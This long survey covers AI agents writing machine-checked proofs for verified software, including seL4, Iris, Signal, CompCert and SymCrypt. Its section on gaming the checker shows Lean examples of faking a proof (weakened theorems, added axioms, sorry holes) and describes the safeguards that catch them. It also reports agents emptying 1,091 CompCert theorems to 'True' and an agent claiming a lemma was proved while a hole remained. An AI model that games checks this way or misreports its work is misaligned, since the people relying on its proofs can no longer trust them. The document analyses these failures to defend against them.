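Models still make many mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7.8 million proof steps that its system tried on 241 seL4 theorems it failed to prove. Isabelle rejected about 70% of the steps. In 60% of those rejections, the model had cited a fact that was not available at that point in the proof, often one it had made up.

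These errors waste computing time, but they can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

### How software proofs differ from mathematical ones

Competition problems in mathematics usually rely on standard definitions and are hard because the solver has to find the right idea. Proofs about software often consist of many routine steps that need no clever idea, but most of the definitions and invariants they use exist only in the project being verified.

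He and colleagues give an example from seL4, a theorem that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling references, swapping two capabilities will not create any. The human proof expands the definition of the swap, then repeatedly works backwards through the operations and simplifies the result until no goals remain. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to write this proof, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused the seL4 project's own tactic for working backwards and cited lemmas that do not exist.

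A project can have tens of thousands of such facts. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) counted about 67,000 theorems and lemmas across 2,016 files in a copy of the seL4 proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to know which ones matter. Its model proved 23% of 105 theorems about seL4's invariants when given only the theorem, and 54% when also given the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used.

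### Results on seL4 and Iris

All four groups removed human proofs from finished projects and had a model write new ones. Three tested their systems on seL4, and Kan and colleagues used Iris, a framework in Rocq for proving concurrent programs correct.

| Work | Model | Theorems | Proved | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on seL4 proofs | 660 from seL4 | 52% | Up to 256 attempts each |
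| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B, trained on seL4 proofs | About 2,800 from seL4 | 78% | 139 minutes per successful proof, on average |
| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, no extra training | 200 from seL4 | 63% | About 30 model queries each |
| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, no extra training | 4,257 from Iris | 100% | 321 seconds each, on average |

Zhang and colleagues' model writes each proof in one pass, without using error messages from the checker. It proved 37% of the theorems within 5 attempts and 50% within 128. Doubling the limit to 256 added little.

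The system from He and colleagues builds a proof one step at a time. The model suggests up to 128 next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard any result that has a counterexample or repeats an earlier one. If the search fails, the system calls Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers. Sledgehammer alone proved 40% of the theorems, so the new system proved roughly twice as many as the existing tool. It found 58% of its proofs within ten minutes, and the average time is high because a few took much longer. Running the search with commercial models instead of the group's own cost about $4.10 per theorem.

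PROMISE, the system Ahn and colleagues built, searches seL4's existing proofs for ones whose goals changed in a similar way and shows the model the pattern of tactics without the lemma names. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it proved 85 of 100 easier lemmas and 40 of 100 harder ones, but with the newer GPT-4.1 it proved only 69 and 33. PROMISE beat two earlier methods in most comparisons, but Ahn and colleagues had to rebuild both methods themselves for the test.

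The AI prover Aria proved every lemma in the four core parts of Iris. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. The run took about 380 hours of model time, and nobody intervened after starting it. Kan and colleagues used a subscription and did not report a cost per proof. Aria also proved all 318 lemmas in a Rocq library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight.

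### Why the success rates differ so much

We can't rank the four methods by these percentages, because the models, the help they received and the theorems all differed. The model probably matters most. In a test by He and colleagues on a sample of 200 seL4 theorems, DeepSeek v3.2, a general model they had not trained further, proved 5.5% by itself and 52% with their search, retrieval of similar proofs and Sledgehammer. Their own model, a small Mistral model trained on seL4, proved 70%. Without that training, it proved none, even with the search.

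None of the three seL4 experiments used a coding agent like Claude Code to search for proofs, check them and repair them in a full loop. Their success rates therefore reflect small or older models and do not show that seL4 is harder than Iris. Kan and colleagues found a similar gap between models on Iris. The open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas in a set with short proofs, but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed on proofs longer than about fifty lines, while Opus 4.7 wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

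The theorems also vary in difficulty. The model from Zhang et al. proved 72% of the theorems in one part of seL4 but only 28% in the part that links the kernel's design to its C code. The system from He et al. proved 78% of theorems overall but only about 20% of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, so the theorems it proved account for only 36% of the lines of human proof.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 71% of expert effort. To get this figure, they gave the system the opening lines of each human proof and measured how many lines it needed to finish the proof. The estimate gives a two-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one, so it probably overstates the saving. The 36% figure is more cautious because it counts only proofs that the system finished without help.

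The models may also have been trained on the original proofs, because the seL4 and Iris proofs are public. Both Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues kept the tested theorems out of their own training data, but the underlying models could already have been trained on them. Kan and colleagues cut their agent off from the internet and the project's version history, so it could not look up the proofs during the test. Most of the generated proofs differ from the originals, including 94% of those by Zhang and colleagues' model, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, a model can still reproduce the idea of a proof from its training data in a different form.

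Kan and colleagues therefore also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. Aria proved all of them in under two hours. But published Rocq proofs covered the same material, so this was partly a test of translation.

### Scores on Verina and other benchmarks

Verina is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best result in the 2025 Verina paper was 4.9% of the proofs on the first attempt. Harmonic has since claimed that its own system proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved another 23. Logical Intelligence claims a score of 100% for its own system.

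In outside tests, Li and colleagues ran the ordinary coding agents Claude Code and Codex with four recent models. Every combination solved all 189 Verina tasks, writing both the program and the proof to a fixed specification. This makes both companies' results believable but does not confirm them. It also means a perfect score on Verina no longer sets a system apart.

Another benchmark, NTP4VC, has 600 proof obligations from real verified projects. In the original tests, general language models proved less than 2% of them. Claude Code with Opus 5 proved 589, while EasyProver proved 588 and showed that 9 others were false. EasyProver's more elaborate harness mostly helps here by identifying false statements.

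### New theorems about Rust programs

Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, responded to these near-perfect scores by generating harder tasks. Their task set, AEGIS, starts from programming puzzles on the website LeetCode. An AI agent writes a solution in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. The pipeline runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps the program only if their outputs match and pass the tests. This left 2,045 programs from 2,356 puzzles. Another agent then wrote 11,533 statements about them for a prover to settle. Although the puzzles are public, the statements are new, so no model could have been trained on their proofs.

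The translated programs can fail in the same ways as real code, which makes the proofs harder. One example is a Rust function that adds up a list of 32-bit numbers. In mathematics the sum always exists, but in Rust an addition can overflow, so the Lean translation gives every addition two possible results, a number or a failure. To prove that the function never fails, an agent has to find a loop invariant that limits the running total. If the list has at most 1,000 numbers and none is above 1,000, the total after k numbers is at most 1,000k. The total therefore never exceeds a million, far below the 32-bit limit of about 4.3 billion.

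Ganguly and colleagues ran EasyProver with Claude Fable 5 on a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 1,054 (52.7%). It did better on statements about edge cases (84%) than on explicit contracts (31%), and on easy puzzles (67%) than on hard ones (38%). The same system had proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

The 52.7% could understate what agents can do. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because an AI wrote them and the initial screening would not catch every error. A longer time limit might also raise the figure, since Aria spent hours on its hardest lemmas. But agents might do worse in practice, because all the programs are short and self-contained. AEGIS leaves out programs that keep data between calls, use hash tables or let several references freely share the same memory, all of which are common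 in deployed software.

### How agents can game the checker

The kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If an agent can edit the file, it can pass the check without doing the job. Suppose that its task is to prove in Lean that the copy function described earlier writes only inside its buffer:

```
theorem safe (n cap : Nat) (h : n ≤ cap) : WritesInside n cap
```

The agent could cheat in any of these ways:

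```
-- This weakened theorem covers only empty copies
theorem safe (n cap : Nat) (h : n = 0) : WritesInside n cap := ...
```

-- Add an axiom that assumes the answer
axiom shortcut (n cap : Nat) : WritesInside n cap
theorem safe (n cap : Nat) (h : n ≤ cap) : WritesInside n cap :=
  shortcut n cap

-- Leave a hole in the proof
theorem safe (n cap : Nat) (h : n ≤ cap) : WritesInside n cap := by sorry
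```

Lean would compile all of these, with only a warning about the hole. The agent could also delete the theorem, or redefine WritesInside so that it is always true.

EasyProver prevents this by freezing the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so the agent can change the proof but not the theorem or the definitions above it. A separate program, Lean Comparator, then compiles the finished file and lists every axiom that the theorem and its helper lemmas depend on. Lean treats a hole as a special axiom, so the list also shows any hole the agent left in a helper lemma. EasyProver accepts the proof only if every axiom is on an approved list.

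Aria applies similar rules during the work. Its harness blocks any edit that adds an axiom, a new import or Rocq's version of a hole. After each attempt, it checks that the original lemma is still there, unchanged. Kan and colleagues stress that the kernel's check alone is not enough, because a file can pass it after an agent has dropped the lemma it was supposed to prove.

These rules protect a statement from the agent proving it, but they can't fix a bad statement. For example, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a worthless proof will pass the audit. Ganguly and colleagues filtered out such statements before giving AEGIS tasks to the prover.

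### What still defeats the agents

The experiments on seL4 and Iris don't test much of the work that invariants require, because people had already chosen the invariants and stated every lemma. The size of the lemmas also affects how often the AI succeeds. The Lean version of one part of Iris has 72 lemmas, while the Rocq version covers the same material in 49 larger ones. Aria proved 90% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Rocq lemmas.

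Agents can invent invariants for a single algorithm. On AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms, Li and colleagues' system wrote both the code and the proof for 75 or 76 of them, depending on the model. A kernel is harder because an agent may prove many lemmas before it finds an operation that breaks an invariant, and it then has to discard finished work. MAESTRO did this in a mathematical proof, where it traced two failures to an early choice and discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which it had already proved. No agent in these experiments did the same for the invariants of a whole kernel.

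Concurrency is less of an obstacle than it was. Aria proved all 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries in RustBelt, an Iris project. The libraries include Arc, Mutex and RwLock, which let threads share data. The proofs took about twice as long on average as those in the core of Iris. But people had already designed the ghost state, the bookkeeping that exists only in the proof and tracks how threads may change shared data. Designing ghost state for a new concurrent program requires understanding how its threads cooperate. AEGIS does not test this ability because it contains no concurrent programs.

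The experiments also provide little evidence of how well AI handles changes that affect many proofs. The test theorems come from finished projects in which people had already proved almost all of them. After a change like seL4's single-use capabilities, which took about a person-year of proof repair, some of the old lemmas are false and others need different assumptions. An agent has to work out whether a lemma is hard to prove, no longer true or no longer needed. MAESTRO can do this when it repairs a single program, keeping the lemmas that still hold and removing those about the old code, but Li and colleagues did not test it on a system with thousands of connected proofs.

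## What real software have AI agents verified so far?

The experiments on seL4 and Iris tested agents on single lemmas. Verifying a whole program also requires writing its specification, describing the language or processor it runs on, and splitting it into parts that agents can prove separately. In autumn 2026, three teams reported doing this with proof agents. Google DeepMind verified part of the messaging app Signal, a university team moved the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean, and a Microsoft-led team verified parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows.

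### Signal's protocol, down to machine instructions

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. It starts with a handshake, PQXDH, which gives two people a shared secret even if one of them is offline and has only left keys on a server. The Triple Ratchet then derives a new key for every message and keeps mixing in fresh secrets. As Libnanews explains, an attacker who steals the current key should not be able to work out earlier ones (forward secrecy). Once the two devices have exchanged new secrets, the attacker should also lose access to later messages, unless they can still get into a device (post-compromise security). The handshake and the ratchet both include a component meant to withstand quantum computers.

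EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agent system, AlphaProof Code, worked on a small command-line program linked with libsignal, not the Signal app itself. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The team compiled it for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use, and the agents proved properties of the resulting machine code. Kohli and Chaudhuri claim that nobody had verified an implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, with or without AI. By comparison, HACL* covers the separate algorithms that such a protocol uses, not a whole conversation.

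According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people set the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as writing specifications, proving lemmas and coordinating the others. The agents, which ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how a Linux process behaves. They then wrote specifications of libsignal's cryptographic code, and human experts reviewed every one. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million show that the binary meets the specifications.

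A small example shows why the machine-code layer is so long. Suppose the program has just checked whether a message is genuine and has put the result, 1 for yes, in register w0. The next two instructions might be:

```
cmp   w0, #1      // compare the result with 1
b.ne  reject      // if they differ, jump to the code that rejects
```

In the Lean model of the processor, cmp sets a flag called Z to 1 exactly when the two values are equal, and b.ne jumps exactly when Z is 0. The program gets past these two lines only if w0 is 1, so it never shows a forged message. If the compiler had wrongly produced b.eq, which jumps when the values are equal, the proof would fail even though the source code was right. The proof also has to show that neither instruction changed memory or any other register, because later steps rely on those values. None of this is difficult, but agents have to do it for every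 instruction the theorem covers.

### What the Signal theorems cover

The protocol proofs come in two kinds. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box that only the right key opens, and shows that no sequence of steps allowed by the model reveals the secret to an attacker. A computational proof, which is more realistic, treats messages as strings of bits and lets the attacker run any algorithm that finishes in reasonable time. It shows that breaking the protocol would mean breaking one of the cryptographic algorithms it uses. EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The team has a symbolic proof that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum attacker. The evidence for quantum resistance is therefore weaker and covers less of the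 protocol.

To test the method, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into separate copies of the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated a symbolic security theorem. Such a proof is better evidence of a bug than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean the agent was not good enough. But the team knew about both bugs in advance, so the test doesn't show how many unknown errors the specifications would miss.

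The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to check. If the 1% refers to the Lean text, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the 26,000 that have to be trusted. The reported line counts vary, and the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives only "over three million lines" of proof.

The proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic algorithms work, so an error in the code for one of them could break the encryption without contradicting any proof. The team also left out key generation. If a phone picked predictable keys, an attacker could read everything even though the theorems were true. The proofs don't cover group conversations or the phone's operating system either. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an app with added code that copies messages before encrypting them, which this kind of proof probably wouldn't catch.

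### What DeepMind's four weeks built on

The verification took four weeks, but specialists had been studying the same protocol for three years. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the verification company helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH after it was published in 2023. Cryspen then worked with Signal on SPQR, the ratchet's post-quantum component, from the first designs to the code. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that earlier verification work at Signal had made theirs faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report. This earlier work may also explain why the researchers found no new vulnerabilities.

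DeepMind did the work free of charge as research and did not disclose what it cost, so outsiders can tell that the proof was fast but not whether it was cheap. The four weeks are calendar time and can't be compared with the 11 person-years of seL4's proof. DeepMind released the specifications and proofs. Other projects could reuse the description of the AArch64 processor, which isn't specific to Signal, and have less new material to write and trust.

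### Why machine-code proofs suit agents

*SafeJIT* (2026) describes another system that agents verified down to the machine code. The system is a just-in-time compiler engine, which translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs. The proof is about 75 times the size of the code. Writing that much proof would be impractical for human experts, but much of the text is repetitive, which isn't an obstacle for agents.

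Agents can also divide the work, because each function's proof depends only on the specifications of the functions it calls. For example, an agent proving a caller of the copy function needs copy's precondition and postcondition, but not a finished proof of copy. Once all the specifications existed, SafeJIT's agents worked in parallel and finished the remaining functions, including the just-in-time compiler, in three days.

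Proofs about machine code can break when addresses change, a problem that proofs about source code don't have. A small change in one function can move everything after it in the compiled program, and a proof that mentions the old addresses then breaks even though nothing important has changed. The SafeJIT proofs refer to addresses by name, so they still hold after the linker moves things. Naming doesn't help when the instructions themselves change. DeepMind's proof covers one binary, so a new version of libsignal or a build for another processor would need at least some new proof.

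Computing power also became a limit. SafeJIT's Lean build grew to more than 1,400 jobs, and some individual proofs took tens of minutes of processor time to check. With several agents building at once, a 128-core machine reached the operating system's limit on open files.

The agents' reports were not fully reliable. One agent reported a lemma as proved although its proof still contained a hole, and corrected this in the next step. The SafeJIT developers therefore checked for holes, changed theorems and unexpected axioms at each milestone, much as EasyProver does. They also banned native_decide, a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts its answer without the kernel checking each step. They recommend routinely asking a different agent to try to refute each claim, which took little effort.

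### Moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean

The original proof of CompCert, a C compiler, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) reports that one expert directing parallel agents ported the current version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The 154 ported modules contain 149,038 lines of Rocq. The Lean version compiles C to assembly code for x86-64, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Its main theorem is the one Leroy proved, semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program behaves as the source program specifies.

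The agents had an existing proof to follow. Leroy and later developers had already chosen the compiler's passes, the relation between program states in each pass and the order of the lemmas. Making these choices is the part of verification that agents find hardest. The six-week figure therefore measures how fast AI can translate and rebuild a proof, and is little evidence of how long a new verified compiler would take.

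The translation still required some invention because Lean lacks some of Rocq's features. For example, CompCert represents a program that runs forever as an infinite sequence of events, and Lean has no direct way to define such data. Wang and colleagues listed 30 such problems before starting. Agents then devised all the solutions and tried them out on small pieces of the compiler.

The team divided the development into 166 units, following the dependencies between them. In each unit, agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents compared these translations with the Rocq source. Once a unit's statements were settled, agents could rebuild its proofs in parallel with all the others. The expert then guided agents through the obligations that the automatic runs had failed to prove, until agents had proved all 4,908 obligations.

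This order was meant to prevent wasted work. Nearly everything in a verified compiler depends on a few shared definitions, such as how memory behaves. If dozens of agents had built proofs on a faulty definition, correcting it would have meant discarding many of them.

### The 1,091 emptied theorems

The first audit found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", the statement that always holds. In a simplified form, the difference looks like this:

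```
-- A faithful translation
theorem pass_correct (p : Source) (a : Target)
    (h : compile p = some a) : Preserves p a := ...
```

-- An emptied one
theorem pass_correct : True := trivial
```

Both theorems have the same name and compile. The kernel rightly accepts the emptied theorem's one-word proof, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiler. EasyProver freezes the statement before the agent starts, but that would not have helped here because agents were writing the statements themselves.

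Some of these errors would probably have been found later, when a proof needed a fact that an emptied lemma failed to provide. But no other proof depends on the final theorem, so an empty version of it could have gone unnoticed. The team held 11 broad rounds of review before accepting the definitions, but later proof work exposed a few defects that the reviews had missed.

The expert intervened 1,071 times. Of these interventions, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, such as deciding which work came next, and only three gave technical direction. The job may still have needed an expert, because someone had to judge that an audit was worth doing before the proofs and recognize that a theorem reading "True" was a serious problem.

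### Does the Lean version match the original?

Nobody has proved that the Lean port and the Rocq original are equivalent. Wang and colleagues rely on their reviews and many tests.

For the main theorem, however, only part of the port has to match. The theorem relates C programs to assembly programs, so a reader has to trust the Lean definitions of what C and assembly mean. An error in the definition of one of the compiler's intermediate languages would not make the theorem false, because the proof must still connect C to assembly. But an error in the definition of C could make the theorem almost worthless. For example, if the Lean version mistakenly classed every division as undefined behaviour, the theorem would give no guarantee about any program that divides.

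The team ran 202 functions from the specifications on 37.4 million inputs and got the same results, bit for bit, as with CompCert. They also compiled more than 18,800 programs with both compilers and found identical code after each of nine stages in the middle of the pipeline. That comparison is good evidence that the port compiles programs the same way, but weaker evidence that it defines C the same way, because two compilers can produce the same code while their theorems rest on different definitions. Part of the definition consists of logical rules, which a test can't simply run, so the reviews matter more for these.

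A check of 75,348 declarations found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. However, the port requires trust in some new software, including Lean's compiler and an unverified layer that passes data between the Lean code and the reused parts of CompCert. Lean's compiler produces C, so building the verified compiler also requires an unverified C compiler.

### Agents improving a verified compiler

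Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs faster without breaking the main theorem. It did this once with the Lean compiler and once with the Rocq original. On 29 small test programs, code compiled by its best Lean version ran 11.7% faster than code compiled by the unmodified CompCert, compared with 2.3% for its best Rocq version. Some of the gap may come from slight differences between the Lean compiler and the original that existed before the agent's changes. It may also be partly due to chance, since there was only one run in each language.

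The experiment is more useful as evidence about maintenance. In the Lean run, the agent produced 106 variants of the compiler in which the code and all the proofs built successfully. It copied parts of loops and reordered instructions, among other changes, and the main theorem still held. The tests on finished seL4 and Iris proofs had not measured whether agents could keep proofs working as code changed. But a compiler pass is fairly self-contained, so the result doesn't show that agents could repair a proof like seL4's, where adding one new kind of capability broke assumptions throughout.

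### SymCrypt: from a published standard to a Lean specification

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows and Microsoft's Azure Linux. Most of it is still in C and assembly, but Microsoft is gradually moving it to Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of this Rust code with 237,000 lines of Lean. The proofs show that the code matches the published standards and never panics (Rust's term for stopping with an error).

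The team copies the standard's pseudocode into Lean, line by line where possible. For example, ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should withstand quantum computers, uses the number-theoretic transform to multiply polynomials quickly. The standard gives this transform as three nested loops. The Lean specification has the same loops and variable names, even where a mathematician would prefer something shorter, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side.

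Reviewers can still miss a mistake, so the team also runs the specification on the standard's official test cases and proves general facts about it. For example, they proved that the loops compute the transform the standard describes in words, and that decryption fails no more often than the designers claimed.

The code that implements the standard looks quite different from the standard itself. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes what engineers add to make the code fast and safe, including bit manipulation, carefully shaped loops and processor-specific instructions. Someone has to prove that the resulting code still implements the same algorithm.

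### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

Aeneas, a tool that AEGIS also uses, translates Rust programs into Lean functions without pointers. It can do this because, while one part of a Rust program holds a reference that lets it change a value, no other part can use that value. Changing the value in place therefore has the same effect as a function that takes the old value and returns a new one. C has no such rule, so two pointers may refer to the same memory. This is why the proof about the copy function needed the assumption that its two regions don't overlap.

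Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with a step from ML-KEM, which often needs the remainder after dividing by 3,329. Division is slow and its timing can leak secrets, so the code multiplies instead:

```
reduce(x):
    quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32     // divide by 2^32, drop the fraction
    x = x - quotient * 3329
```

The theorem is that if x is below 2 × 3,329, then reduce succeeds and returns the remainder of x divided by 3,329. It holds because the constant, 1,290,168, is 2^32 / 3,329 rounded up. Since 1,290,168 × 3,329 = 2^32 + 1,976, multiplying x by the constant and dividing by 2^32 gives x / 3,329 plus an error of less than one millionth. The exact value of x / 3,329 is at least 1/3,329 below the next whole number, so the error is too small to raise the result to that number. Dropping the fraction therefore gives the right quotient, and subtracting 3,329 times the quotient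 from x leaves the remainder. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

As with the AEGIS programs, the proof also has to rule out a failure at every arithmetic step. The largest product in the function is below 8.6 billion, which fits in 64 bits, and the quotient is never large enough to make the subtraction negative. Lean finishes this proof automatically after two short commands. A proof about any function that calls reduce can then use the theorem without analyzing reduce's code again, as long as it shows that x is below the limit.

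Larger programs generate thousands of such proof conditions, which has been a bottleneck. In a June presentation, Lean's developers acknowledged that tools that turn code into these conditions had not scaled so far in either Rocq or Lean (Lean, 2026). They are building faster automation to do this.

### What the SymCrypt agents did, and what remains unproved

Ho and colleagues began verifying without AI and gave agents more of the work as the models improved. Agents now write the proofs, lemmas, loop invariants and specifications of internal functions. People focus on the formal standards and on the theorems about the functions that other programs call. Nobody has to review the rest, because a wrong invariant only makes a proof fail.

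The first component, ML-KEM's transform, took about six months. An agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The team does not give a productivity figure, because its tools improved along with the agents. HACL* may be a fairer baseline. Its simple algorithms took only about a person-week each, so agents save a modest amount of effort on those and more on complicated ones.

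Only some of the verified code is in use. The implementations of ML-KEM and of the hash function SHA-3 are deployed, and verifying them revealed minor flaws. The implementations of other algorithms, including the signature scheme ML-DSA, are experimental, and the team does not claim they are ready for production.

The theorems also depend on more unverified software than DeepMind's do. They are about Rust source code, so users have to trust the Rust compiler. They also have to trust Aeneas and Charon, the tool that prepares the code for Aeneas. The team uses native_decide, which the SafeJIT developers banned. It also had to write descriptions of many special processor instructions by copying their behaviour from the manufacturers' manuals, and the two CompCert bugs on PowerPC came from this kind of description. Unlike HACL*, SymCrypt has no proof that its timing is independent of secrets.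 Its engineers write the code with that aim and test the compiled program for leaks.

Aeneas can't yet translate Rust code that uses concurrency or raw pointers, and it has only limited support for "unsafe" Rust, in which programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks. The team has to describe by hand the functions that use these features. Cryptographic code rarely needs them, but operating systems and servers often do.

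### The Rust-to-Lean pipeline and Signal Shot

Other groups are using the same tools. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification checks production cryptographic code. The company translates the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax, takes the specifications from existing Lean libraries, and uses two commercial AI systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, to write the proofs. None of these components was built for a single project, so another company could in principle assemble the same pipeline.

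Some code has to be rewritten before tools can verify it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes rewriting a function from the cryptographic library Plonky3 in a form the company's tools could handle. The proof applies to the rewritten function, so someone still has to show that the production version behaves the same way or replace it. The company's practical experience is with safe Rust, and it says that software with a lot of unsafe Rust, such as parts of Signal's code, would need additional tools.

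Signal is also the subject of Signal Shot, a public project launched earlier in 2026 by the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark co-founded. Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI* describes the aim as a Lean proof that the protocol is secure both as a design and as running code. According to the slides in *signal shot pre launch*, the project is based on Aeneas and Lean's new automation, and verifying something as large as Signal would be "slow and painful" without that automation.

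Tegmark's slides on the foundation's work show a related effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that libsignal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Contributors coordinate through a public task list and a map showing which functions call which and each function's verification status. This effort could verify some of the low-level cryptography that DeepMind assumed was correct. But it concerns Rust source code, while DeepMind's proof concerns a compiled binary, so combining the two proofs would require trusting the Rust compiler or proving that the binary's arithmetic matches the verified source.

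### Comparing the projects

| Project | Code | Proof and trusted part | Human time | What was new | What was assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | Small compiled program using libsignal | About 6.5 million lines of Lean, resting on 26,000 trusted lines | Four weeks for a team | Security of a deployed protocol, proved for the binary | Low-level cryptography assumed; key generation, apps and phones left out |
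| CompCert4Lean | Compiler whose Rocq code and proofs fill 149,038 lines | 4,908 obligations; trusted definitions of C and x86-64 assembly, plus Lean's compiler | One expert for six weeks | Existing proof rebuilt in Lean | Match with the original rests on reviews and tests; parser, assembler and linker left out |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean, including the trusted standards | Six months for the first component; now days of review per algorithm | Proofs about production Rust as engineers wrote it | Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas and processor instructions trusted; timing left out |
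| Runtime Verification's pipeline | Parts of production cryptographic libraries | Lean proofs from two commercial AI provers | – | Existing translators, specifications and provers combined | Translation tools trusted; unsafe Rust left out |
| Signal Shot | Signal's protocol and its Rust code | – | – | Public effort to prove both design and code | Aeneas trusted |

All of these projects concern cryptography or compilers, fields where people had already verified software by hand. They also started from unusually good descriptions of what the code should do. SymCrypt's algorithms have official standards, CompCert had a complete formal specification, and Signal publishes its protocol, which cryptographers had already modelled. Even so, DeepMind's researchers reported that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications." None of the teams worked on a browser, a database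 or an ordinary business application, for which no comparable description exists.

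## Where would the specifications come from?

A proof agent can only prove what somebody has stated, and for most software nobody has yet stated enough.

### Specifying a sort

Sorting shows how easily a short specification can miss something. A first attempt might require only that the output is in order, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 1. Each row of this table adds a requirement to those above it.

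| Requirement | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it also occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every item in the input also occurs in it | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

The last requirement makes the output a permutation of the input (the same items in some order), so the three rows above it are unnecessary. The complete specification is therefore two lines long: the output is in order, and it is a permutation of the input. The same two lines work for a ten-line sort and a tuned library routine of several hundred lines.

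A specification can also be too strict. If a specification for sorting requires each number to be "smaller than the next" instead of "no larger than the next", no program can meet it for a list that contains the same number twice.

If the items are emails sorted by date, the two lines no longer determine the output, because emails with the same date can come in any order. A user may want those emails to keep their original order. Somebody has to choose whether to require this, because it can't be deduced by logic.

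### Five sources, and how long the specifications are

| Source | Example | Length compared with the code |
|---|---|---|
| A generic property | No memory errors | Close to nothing per program |
| A published standard | The algorithms in HACL* | 801 lines for 7,225 lines of C |
| A simpler reference program | seL4's executable specification | 13,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C |
| An access or privacy policy | Customers see only their own invoices | A few lines, plus one for each exception |
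| Nothing written down | A word processor | Unknown |

Generic properties don't need a new specification for each program. Memory safety means the same thing for a game as for a bank's server, so one definition per programming language is enough. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust, whose compiler checks ordinary code against the single requirement that it causes no memory errors.

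Freedom from crashes is just as short. To state that a translated Rust function always finishes without failing, Ganguly and colleagues use a theorem with the postcondition "True". A function that overflows or loops forever returns no result, so it can't meet even that. (In the emptied CompCert theorems, "True" was the whole statement and no longer mentioned the program.)

Published standards work well in cryptography, but a standard only helps if the software in use follows it. PDF has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Galois spent several years formalising the standard with the PDF Association, in a DARPA project called SafeDocs. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. Two readers can therefore interpret the same file differently. Galois could not say whether most of the files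 in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. Its finished specification neither matched existing readers nor defined what correct readers should do.

A reference program is easier to understand than the real one, but it is not always shorter. The reference for SymCrypt's fast reduce function is a single expression, the remainder of x divided by 3,329. This advantage in length disappears for a whole operating-system kernel such as seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a finding that the specifications of seL4's components grew roughly in proportion to their code. If the only reference is the old program itself, the specification is as long as the code and includes its bugs.

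An access policy limits who may see or change what. For a billing website it might be:

```
for every user u and invoice v:
    if the site shows v to u,
    then u owns v, or u is an accountant for v's owner
```

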